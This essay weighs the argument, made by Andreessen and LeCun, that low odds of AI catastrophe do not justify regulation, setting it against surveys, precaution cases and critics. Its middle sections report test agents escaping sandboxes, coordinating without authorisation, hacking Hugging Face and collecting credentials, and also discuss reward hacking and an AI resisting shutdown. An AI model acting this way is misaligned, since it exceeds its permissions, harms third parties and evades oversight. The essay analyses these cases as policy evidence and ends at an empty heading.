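# The argument that low odds of AI catastrophe do not justify regulation

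## Who makes the argument, and what it consists of

Some technologists and researchers argue that an AI catastrophe is so unlikely, and precaution against it so damaging, that governments should not regulate artificial intelligence to prevent it. Catastrophe here means human extinction, or a comparably bad and permanent outcome, caused by AI. The two most prominent proponents of this argument are Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, and Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind current AI. Their opponents include many people who build the most capable systems, some of whom put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten or more.

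### The dispute of 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of experts signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability and proposed no policy, so signers could still oppose every proposed AI bill. But it came out soon after an open letter calling for a pause on AI experiments, and Andreessen saw such warnings as a push for new restrictions.

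A week after the statement, Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" on the website of his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The essay was 7,000 words long, according to Fortune's *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023). Andreessen discussed five feared consequences of AI, from extinction to mass unemployment, and dismissed four of them. Later that month he told Fortune (2023) that he had stepped in because politicians faced demands for regulation "under conditions of hysteria".

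Andreessen has money at stake, and he ends the essay by promising his firm's full support to the people building AI. That doesn't refute his argument, but it is relevant by his own standard, since he tells readers to discount professional AI-risk researchers because they are "paid to be doomers".

Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, presented it as a follow-up to the June essay. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described it as the brashest attack on technology regulation Silicon Valley had heard in years. The manifesto added a moral charge. Andreessen wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder".

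Andreessen also named enemies, which he described as bad ideas, not bad people. The passage that 404 Media quoted lists "existential risk", "risk management" and the "Precautionary Principle". The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which protective measures need not wait for proof of harm. The strong versions require a developer to show that an activity is safe before starting it. In June Andreessen had addressed the feared harms one at a time, but by October he was objecting to the practice of planning for them.

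This outlook is a form of accelerationism, the view that society should deliberately speed up technological development. The online movement that applies it to AI calls itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a play on effective altruism, the philosophical movement that produced much of the worry about AI causing human extinction. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?*, a hostile source, defines accelerationists as people who think faster progress is "just about always better" and regulation therefore "just about always bad". People who hold that view have little need to assess each proposed regulation separately.

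LeCun is a scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks. He then served as chief AI scientist at Meta and now has his own company, AMI Labs. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, the journalist Emily Forlini (2026) reports him saying that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the interview, however, "zero concerns" referred to recent incidents of AI agents going astray rather than to human extinction. One such incident was the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was running.

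### The argument in four premises

Neither man has published a full cost-benefit calculation, and neither sets his case out step by step. Put in order, the shared argument runs:

1. The odds of an AI catastrophe are negligible.
2. Precaution is costly, because it delays or forfeits what AI would bring.
3. Regulation would remove little of whatever risk there is.
4. The costs of regulating therefore outweigh the benefits.

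This reasoning implies a test. A rule is worth having if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of catastrophe without the rule, r is the share of that risk the rule removes, L is the size of the loss, and C is the cost of the rule, including any benefits of AI that it delays or prevents. The product p × L is the expected loss, and multiplying it by r gives the part of that loss which the rule averts. Suppose p is one in a thousand and a rule removes a tenth of the risk. The rule then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in ten thousand, and the question is whether so small a reduction in the chance of so large a loss is worth C.

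Low odds alone do not determine whether a rule is justified. A rule that costs little can be justified at odds too low to justify an expensive one. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe, p, at 20 percent should still reject a rule that does nothing to reduce the risk, because r is then zero.

The inequality also leaves out the smaller harms a rule may prevent, which count in its favor whatever the value of p. The value of r can also be negative, if a rule holds back careful developers while careless ones carry on. Andreessen's warning that China may win "global AI dominance" is mainly a claim about C, but it would also bear on r if Chinese developers took fewer precautions than American ones.

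Of the four quantities, p has had by far the most attention. AI researchers call a person's estimate of it p(doom), a half-joking shorthand that goes back at least to a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong and became widely known in 2023. Two people who quote the same p(doom) may differ on whether it covers only extinction or any permanent loss of human control, whether it applies to the next ten years or the next hundred, and whether it assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability).

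Even so, the gap between the sceptics and their colleagues is too wide for definitions to explain. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more.

### Where Andreessen and LeCun differ

Andreessen rejects the question of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so public lists that give his p(doom) as zero slightly misdescribe him. In the a16z essay, he calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" because, he argues, AI is mathematics and code, is not alive, and wants nothing. In the inequality, this amounts to setting p at zero, so no rule passes, however cheap and effective. The cost of precaution and the failings of regulators then no longer matter. Andreessen still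 spends pages on them, which suggests that he wants his case to hold even for readers who reject his view of what AI is.

Andreessen also needs those other premises because he accepts one of the feared consequences. He agrees that people with bad intentions, from common criminals to hostile states, will use AI to do harm, such as building a bioweapon. A catastrophe that people cause with AI is still an AI catastrophe, and the category error doesn't apply to it, because terrorists do have goals. He therefore relies on a claim about r, that new rules would add little because existing criminal law already covers these acts and using AI for defense is better protection.

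LeCun does give low odds. The same lists credit him with a figure below 0.01 percent, from April 2024, and with the remark that an asteroid is more likely to wipe out humanity. But a 0.01 percent chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. Someone who accepts that estimate still has to consider what a given rule would cost and achieve before rejecting it.

LeCun's reasons are also about engineering, so evidence could change them. At a forum in Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction, said that current systems are not smart enough to control humanity, and argued against slowing development, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He added that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, provided that there are proper safety standards. The comparison is surprising from an opponent of precaution, because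 governments certify every airliner before it carries passengers. LeCun did not say who should set the standards for AI, but the position he stated there rules out a slowdown and leaves room for many other measures.

His account of the Hugging Face hack supports the same conclusion. He told Forlini that the agents did what their operators had asked, and that the incident was "totally preventable" because the enclosures that should have held them were "leaky and horribly designed". If he is right, a rule requiring sound enclosures would have had a high r for such accidents.

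### What "regulation" can mean

A ban or a pause stops development, permanently or for a time. Licensing allows development only with a government's permission. Mandatory testing requires a developer to check a system for dangerous abilities or behavior before releasing it, and perhaps to let outsiders repeat the checks. Disclosure rules make developers report what they already know, such as test results and accidents. Liability makes the developer pay for damage after it happens but requires nothing beforehand. These rules differ so much in C and r that we can infer little about whether one is justified from whether another is.

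In his a16z essay, Andreessen criticizes severe proposals, ranging from a ban on AI development to air strikes on data centers. He argues that only a world government watching every computer could enforce a ban. That objection does not apply to a requirement to publish safety tests, which a state could impose on a few large companies. His other main objection is regulatory capture, the tendency of regulation to serve the established firms it should restrain. This objection applies best to licensing, because requiring a license keeps newcomers out.

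Milder rules also burden companies. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups, and the same paperwork is harder for a ten-person firm to handle than for Google. That supports exempting small firms or keeping the forms short, but it is a weak reason to have no rule for the few companies that train the most powerful systems.

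Some opponents of regulation propose liability as the alternative. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, identified nine lines of attack on AI-safety advocates in posts on X, including the claim that existing liability law is enough. The proposal is worth considering for ordinary accidents, but it fails for extinction because nobody would be left to sue. Even a disaster well short of extinction could cause more damage than any company is able to pay for, and the threat of damages that no one can collect does little to make a developer careful.

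### The argument in late 2026

For three years, only specialists, investors and a few legislators argued about this. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade ends (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as their developers intend, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

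Coxon's warning was not new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it to a nearly identical resignation post from May 2024 by Jan Leike of OpenAI, which drew 6.1 million views. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Lichtenberg explains the attention to Coxon's post by saying that the public had meanwhile turned against the industry over data centers and electricity bills. In two polls, at least 71 percent opposed a local data center. There was also a cascade, in which people adopt a belief because they see others holding it. Cascades spread true and false claims equally well, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence about p.

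It did make p(doom) a question for politicians. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, proposed a ban on superintelligence. Constantin reports that when reporters asked President Donald Trump on September 10 whether he had concerns about extinction, he answered, "No, I don't have any," and said he worried about losing the AI race to China, over which he thought the United States had a lead of about a year. Days later he called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". In terms of the inequality, he was putting p near zero and C very high.

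Andreessen kept to his position through the spring and summer, but now emphasized the downsides of regulation. In *Beyond P(doom)*, a conversation published on June 29, 2026 (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he argued that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional and that regulation is one of the causes.

After Coxon's post, his firm's accounts on X were among those attacking AI-safety advocates, along with the White House, the *All-In* podcast and industry-backed political groups such as Leading the Future, according to Johnston, who sides with the advocates. He gathered over 10,000 posts by keyword. Because he searched for accounts that pushed this line, his data show who was loudest but not how many people agree. He also found heavy posting from commentators with no known ties to the industry.

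People well outside these circles also doubt that AI will cause extinction, and not all of them oppose regulation. The psychologist Steven Pinker spent the autumn in a public exchange with Scott Alexander, whose *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) called Pinker's writing on the subject "dishonorable". In November, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) distinguished AI safety from AI doom, so a person can take the first seriously and dismiss the second. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) also holds that AI is already doing harm and carries many real risks, and that talk of the end of the world has made them worse.

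## Why they put the odds near zero, and the replies

### Whether something that is not alive can have goals

Andreessen's "category error" argument depends on the idea that motives come from evolution. In the a16z essay, he argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution made them that way. Software has no such history, he says, so it has no goals and will no more come to life than a toaster will. He adds that people build, own and control it.

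He may well be right that AI is not alive and feels no desire, but the fear of catastrophe doesn't depend on either. Developers train many current systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, a grader scores the results, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely next time. Like evolution, this process produces goal-directed behavior. A toaster stops when it jams, but an agent trained this way tends to look for another route to a high score when one is blocked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known early case, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

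Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the argument simply in a public exchange with LeCun on Facebook in 2019. His example was a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee and a person with some small chance, q, of switching it off on the way. If the robot leaves the person alone, it delivers the coffee with probability 1 − q. If it can disable the person without penalty, it delivers the coffee for certain. So for any q above zero, the robot's best plan is to disable the person, even if it has no hatred or survival instinct. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the way very different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying switched on or gaining more resources.

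LeCun replied that only very stupid engineers would give a powerful machine such a bare objective, with nothing in it to protect people. That is sensible, but it abandons the category-error argument. The dispute is now about whether developers can specify such protections and train a system to keep to them, an engineering problem they might or might not solve.

### Whether anyone can test the fear

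Andreessen also objects to the worriers' method. He asks, "What is the testable hypothesis?", what would falsify it, and how we would know that we were entering a danger zone. He says the worriers usually reply that nobody can prove a catastrophe won't happen. He compares them to millenarian sects, which expect the present world to end and a purified one to follow. LeCun has used similar language. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* quotes him on "apocalyptic cults", and he told Forlini that effective altruists in the AI companies suffer from "paranoia".

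Andreessen's questions are fair, and nobody can test in advance the claim that AI will cause extinction or the claim that it will never become dangerous. But parts of the case for worry involve predictions about models that exist now. These include the predictions that agents trained to score well will cheat, in more elaborate ways as they become more capable, and that agents stuck on a hard task will gather access that nobody gave them. Researchers can check both, and OpenAI now has a test that measures how often a model breaks into computer infrastructure during a hacking exercise. If more capable models did this less often even without extra safeguards, the case for worry would be weaker. A bad result supports only one of the many steps in that case, since a model that cheats is still far from one that could kill everybody.

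The comparison with cults might explain why people hold a false belief, but it can't establish that the belief is false. Andreessen half concedes this when he writes that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". His better point is that important new technologies have regularly set off panics. A long record of false alarms is a reason to doubt the next one. But it is weaker evidence about extinction than about lesser harms, because if an alarm about extinction had come true, no one would be alive to compile the record.

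### LeCun's case from engineering

LeCun expects engineers to give machines objectives, but he denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. In 2023 he told the BBC that the idea of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines", according to Digital Trends. This is a good answer to films in which robots come to resent their makers, but it does not answer Russell's example of a robot that disables a person when its only goal is to fetch coffee.

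LeCun also told the BBC that computers would without question become more intelligent than humans, though that could be decades away, TechSpot reported. So his low odds depend on how the change happens. He said people in 1930 could not have explained how to make a turbojet safe, because nobody had invented one yet. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable, and he expects them to do the same with AI. The comparison relies on a premise he stated in Seoul in October 2026, when, according to 박, he said that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and take control.

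But jet travel became safe partly because survivors could study disasters. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight. Investigators recovered wreckage and traced the failure to metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed how they built cabins. Developers can learn from most AI accidents in the same way, but not from a catastrophe that leaves no one to study it. LeCun's comparison therefore holds only if smaller failures reliably come first and developers act on them. An AI system, unlike a jet engine, might also find ways to pass safety tests without being safe.

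LeCun is also unworried because he considers present systems weak. In 2024 he called the idea that AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity "complete B.S.", and TechSpot reports his view that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence. His record of predicting what these models can't do is mixed. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object resting on a table moves when you push the table. By the spring of 2023, GPT-4 could answer questions of this kind.

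In Seoul, LeCun described a different limit, saying that current AI only reproduces knowledge humanity has already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Those are now large exceptions. As early as July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. An AI system would also have to excel at software to escape its developer's control or help build its successor. LeCun may still be right that language models understand the physical world poorly and that robots will need a different kind of system. An AI that could act only through computers would have more difficulty killing everyone, but it could still get people to do physical tasks by paying or deceiving them.

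### The Hugging Face incident

The hack of July 2026 is the best available test of these claims, because LeCun and his critics both cite it. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to contain their actions. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave each other messages through a shared software service, and from there they found a way onto the internet. They then searched other companies' systems for the answers.

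Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. The company had detected the attack, fixed the security holes and counted more than 17,000 recorded events, but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. On July 20, OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, which had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and taken a limited amount of private data. The agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

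LeCun's claim that the agents did as they were asked is partly right. They were trying to pass a test they had been assigned, and they showed no hostility to people. But OpenAI had not asked them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized. One stopped for that reason, then resumed when another agent sent it a go-ahead that no human had given. Others refused to take part. Most of the agents already had the correct answer to their task and continued because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

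Some of them also stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, and it occurred in systems that nobody believes to be alive. The behavior is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's assurance that people control AI.

There is strong evidence for LeCun's claim that the incident was "totally preventable". OpenAI found afterwards that the instructions and software it uses for the public ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test. A monitoring system like the one it now runs would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. So better engineering would probably have stopped this attack.

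Yet OpenAI did not prevent it. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, and on June 27 a security tool raised an alert about related activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided the test could continue. As the jet-engine comparison requires, smaller failures came first, but the company did not act on them in time. Outsiders have limited means of checking why. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13.

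Critics of the companies therefore treat poor oversight as part of the risk. Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, argues that companies should withdraw such agents until they can fix them, as a carmaker would recall cars with defective brakes. He also quotes David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI, as saying that the industry still does its safety work too much like a start-up. The critics have the stronger argument here, because the p in the inequality is the chance of catastrophe with companies as they are, including the ones that build leaky sandboxes.

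The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents got in each other's way, made little effort to hide from OpenAI, and lost their access once staff understood what was happening. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists abilities that a system would need to improve greatly before it could threaten humanity, including long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. The hack showed agents escaping confinement and cooperating without permission, but not deceiving their operators for months or acquiring any means of killing people on a large scale. It should raise p for someone who had put it at zero because they believed machines have no goals. How much anyone else should change their estimate depends on how likely they think the remaining steps are.

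### Where LeCun's number comes from

LeCun's figure of below 0.01 percent is less solid than its precision suggests. It appears in TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, an April 2024 article mainly about another researcher, which reports LeCun's estimate second hand. The campaign group PauseAI lists only the comparison "less likely than an asteroid". In September 2026 Axios quoted LeCun himself, who said that any guess is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

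These three statements imply very different odds. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance that an asteroid or comet destroys humanity's future in the next century at about one in a million, and the chance that nuclear war does at about one in a thousand. Taken literally, the asteroid remark implies odds for AI at least a hundred times lower than 0.01 percent, while the nuclear remark would allow odds several times higher than 0.01 percent. It is fairer to read all three as ways of saying "very unlikely" than as measurements, but the difference matters a good deal when deciding how much precaution is justified.

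### What the experts estimate

The largest surveys give much higher numbers. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,778 of them answered, about 15 percent of those it contacted. It asked one group for the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was higher, at 14.4 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. When it asked another group about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, with no time limit, the median was 10 percent. The higher median is odd, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome.

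Wording changed other answers even more. The respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but put the date when machines could fully automate every occupation at 2116. An occupation is arguably just a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. People with strong views may also have been more willing to answer, and we don't know which way that would skew the results. The 2024 survey that Alexander cites suggests that concern has not faded, but it does not show that researchers can estimate the odds of catastrophe.

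Forecasters with good records give lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate at predicting world events, put it at 0.38 percent. PauseAI also quotes the specialists' 12 percent for an AI catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates barely converged. Even the superforecasters' figure is almost forty times LeCun's upper limit.

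### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Some of the people who give these estimates don't trust them. Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, but he told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes him in 2024 putting it above 50 percent. The higher figure was his own impression, and the lower one takes into account colleagues who disagree.

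In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction. They say a forecaster can support a probability in three ways. The first is to count how often similar events have happened, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. The second is to derive it from a well-tested theory, but nobody has such a theory of how advanced AI will behave. The third is to rely on personal judgment, which we normally trust because of the forecaster's record, but a record helps little with rare events. A forecaster who says 1 percent and one who says 0.01 percent will both look right nearly every time, so it would take a very large number of comparable cases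 to tell which of them is better.

They are persuasive about the numbers, but their objection applies to LeCun's 0.01 percent as much as to Hinton's 10 percent. In March 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen tried to use uncertainty as an argument for going ahead with AI. He wrote on his blog, Marginal Revolution, that nobody could foresee where AI would lead, any more than people could foresee the effects of the printing press, and that extinction was a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine.

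Scott Alexander replied within weeks, in *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), that Cowen had gone from "we have no idea what will happen" to "so it will be fine". If you know nothing about whether "bloxors" are "greeble", two words Alexander made up, your estimate should be 50 percent, not zero. The example is limited because the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Extinction gets 50 percent if the only alternative is survival, and far less if it is one of a hundred imagined futures. But Alexander is right about the fallacy. "Negligible" is an estimate too, and someone who thinks all such estimates are worthless cannot use it as a premise. LeCun at least gives reasons for his estimate. He expects progress to be gradual and engineers to correct their mistakes in time. In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI did not correct its mistakes in the roughly six weeks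 between the first warning and the break-in.

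## What regulation is said to cost and to achieve

### Deaths from delay

Andreessen's boldest claim about the harm of regulation is that slowing AI amounts to murder. He bases this on his manifesto's claim, quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), that AI can save lives "if we let it". About 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that better medicine could cure. If AI would bring a cure, a rule that delays it by a year causes the deaths of everyone who dies waiting. People already reason this way about drug approval, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out a formal version of the argument for AI.

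Andreessen counts the deaths caused by slowing AI down but leaves out those caused by releasing it too soon. If slowing AI down is murder, so is releasing a system that kills people whom a few more months of testing would have saved. His argument depends on the difference between the two totals, and he doesn't estimate either one.

The first total also depends on which AI a rule slows. AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes, needed only a tiny fraction of the computing power at which the recent state laws apply. But general-purpose models do a growing share of scientific work, so slowing them would probably delay some cures, though nobody knows how many.

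Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus for the claim that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of the value it creates. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* supports this figure, reporting Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in American business since the Second World War kept about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from their innovations. Their share starts at about 7 percent and shrinks as competitors catch up.

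This supports the cost premise in one way. When a rule delays a useful product, the company's lost profit is a small part of the loss and its customers bear most of the rest, so adding up compliance bills will understate C. But Nordhaus's 2 percent covers only how benefits are divided between sellers and buyers, not harm to third parties. A company that would bear only a small share of the harm from a catastrophe also has too little reason to prevent one.

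### The precautionary principle and nuclear power

The weak version of the precautionary principle appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use scientific doubt as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures", but what they should do is left open.

The UN's 1982 World Charter for Nature states the strong form of the precautionary principle, that an activity "should not proceed" if people do not fully understand its potential harms. In a reply to the manifesto, the economist John Quiggin (2023) defends a version of this for some fields only. He points out that most people want proof of safety for new medicines, but hardly anyone wants it for new restaurant menus.

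The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the standard objection to the strong precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Every course of action carries some risk, including regulation and doing nothing, so the principle taken literally forbids all of them. Andreessen's charge that slowing AI is a form of murder has the same defect. He applies the principle to slowing AI, treating the possibility that this will kill people as enough to condemn it.

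Andreessen is wrong that the precautionary principle "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear ...", as AI for Less Suffering quotes him. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, traces it to the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "foresight principle", in German clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s. The West German government formally introduced it in a 1984 report to parliament, according to Eyres (2020) in *How coronavirus has led to the return of the precautionary principle*. West Germany's Atomic Energy Act of 1959 did use the word *Vorsorge*, as a condition for licensing a reactor, but one stated purpose of the act was to promote nuclear power, and the country built a large nuclear industry under it.

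The evidence better supports his claim about the harm done by fear of nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and two more by 2017. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, uses hourly data from power plants to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It finds that coal plants and imported electricity filled most of the gap, and that the extra air pollution killed roughly 1,100 people a year. It puts the total cost at about $12 billion a year, far above even the highest estimates of what Germany saved in accident risk and waste disposal.

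Japan shut down its reactors too, and electricity prices rose more in some regions than in others. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used those differences to estimate that higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. People facing higher prices used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the Fukushima accident.

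These are estimates from models, since individual deaths can't be traced to a reactor closure, but together they make a strong case that precaution can kill more people than the danger it guards against. They don't give a value of C for AI. Economists could calculate the German figure because they knew what would replace nuclear power and how deadly coal smoke is. They could also put an upper limit on the damage from a reactor accident, which nobody can do for a catastrophe that might include extinction.

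Governments have also acted too late. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) dates the first credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and predicted that asbestos cancers would kill many thousands of Europeans in the 50 years after the report. The agency chose hazards that turned out to be real, so its cases can't show how often early warnings are false, just as Andreessen's one example can't show how often precaution is a mistake. Quiggin adds genetic engineering as a case of neither mistake. Early caution left room for research, which showed fairly convincingly that food from modified crops was as safe as other food.

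### McGinnis's case, and a legal reply

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, has argued against regulating AI for existential risk since 2010. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) called it quite plausible that machines would match and then surpass human intelligence, but he worried that a country that restricted AI research would give a military advantage to "the worst nations on earth". He wanted governments to subsidize AI designed not to harm people.

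In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), McGinnis argues that regulators cannot tell which research is dangerous, partly because the dangers are neither imminent nor probable. He thinks a treaty would fail because no country can verify what another's laboratories are doing. He weighs the benefits of AI, which he considers certain, against a risk that experts dispute, and concludes that regulators should not make rules until they know more.

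That comparison is lopsided because, even if AI's benefits are certain, a rule would prevent only some of them, and how many is as uncertain as anything else in the debate. The point about dangerous lines of research is stronger. It is a serious objection to banning particular kinds of research, but a weaker one to the laws governments have since written, which apply to the largest models and require developers to look for dangerous abilities.

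McGinnis relies on Sunstein's criticism of precaution. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) reply that Sunstein makes an exception, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Under this principle, regulators should choose the least costly means of reducing the danger and need not first show that the benefits exceed the costs. The three law professors argue from this principle and the human right to life that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's existential risk.

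They read Sunstein correctly, but the legal duty is doubtful. They concede that a reversed burden of proof lacks sufficient international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to infer one in a 2010 case about pulp mills. They nevertheless propose that no AI product should reach the market until its developers fully understand its potential harms, a standard no current model would meet. Their cost-effectiveness test can help a government find the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, but not decide what level to aim for.

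McGinnis's advice to wait also has a practical problem. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments need years to build the staff and expertise to oversee very powerful AI, so they must start before it arrives.

### Whether rules would work

In the a16z essay, Andreessen writes that he is "not aware of a single actual bad use" of AI that isn't already illegal. He may be nearly right about crimes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a broader case for legal restraint, notes that members of a single US Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills, and many such bills surely overlap with existing law. But while a ban on bioweapons punishes the person who builds one, it doesn't require an AI company to find out beforehand whether its model would help, and the threat of prison does little to deter a terrorist who expects to die. Governments control who can buy explosives even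 though murder is already illegal. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, no human had directed them to, so it is hard to say who committed a crime.

*Why Corporate Regulation Cannot Safeguard Against AI Existential Risks*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the discussion of AI risk neglects people who set out to do harm. Such people will ignore any rule, but most of them will use a model trained by a company, which can test it before they use it.

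Andreessen's other remedy is to use AI to defend against attackers. This works best for software, where a defender can find a vulnerability with the same tool as the attacker and patch it. It works less well against a new virus, because even a quickly designed vaccine must still be manufactured and given to billions of people. Defense also does not replace testing, because defenders prepare better if they know what a model can do before everyone has it.

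His objection that only a police state could enforce a ban is weak for now, because training the most advanced models takes enormous data centers of specialized chips, which a government can find. The objection is stronger in the longer run, because even Druzin and colleagues, who want regulation, agree that the barriers to building AI are falling fast and that our ability to contain its spread is limited. Rules for the largest developers may therefore delay a danger more than remove it, though a delay is still valuable if defenders use the time.

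Andreessen seems to care most about the China argument, and his answer is for the West to develop AI as fast as possible. In the essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes the assumption that giving up safety rules would secure a lasting lead. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. He argues that if rivals catch up within months, each country's rush to develop AI leaves all of them less safe.

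This is persuasive about permanent leads, but a lead of a few months could still matter if AI were about to speed up its own development. The argument against a particular rule then depends on how much delay the rule would cause. A year's pause might well give up the lead, but publishing a safety plan would not. China also regulates its own companies, and since 2023 it has required providers of public chatbots that could sway opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the state, although those rules are mainly about political content.

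### Baptists and Bootleggers

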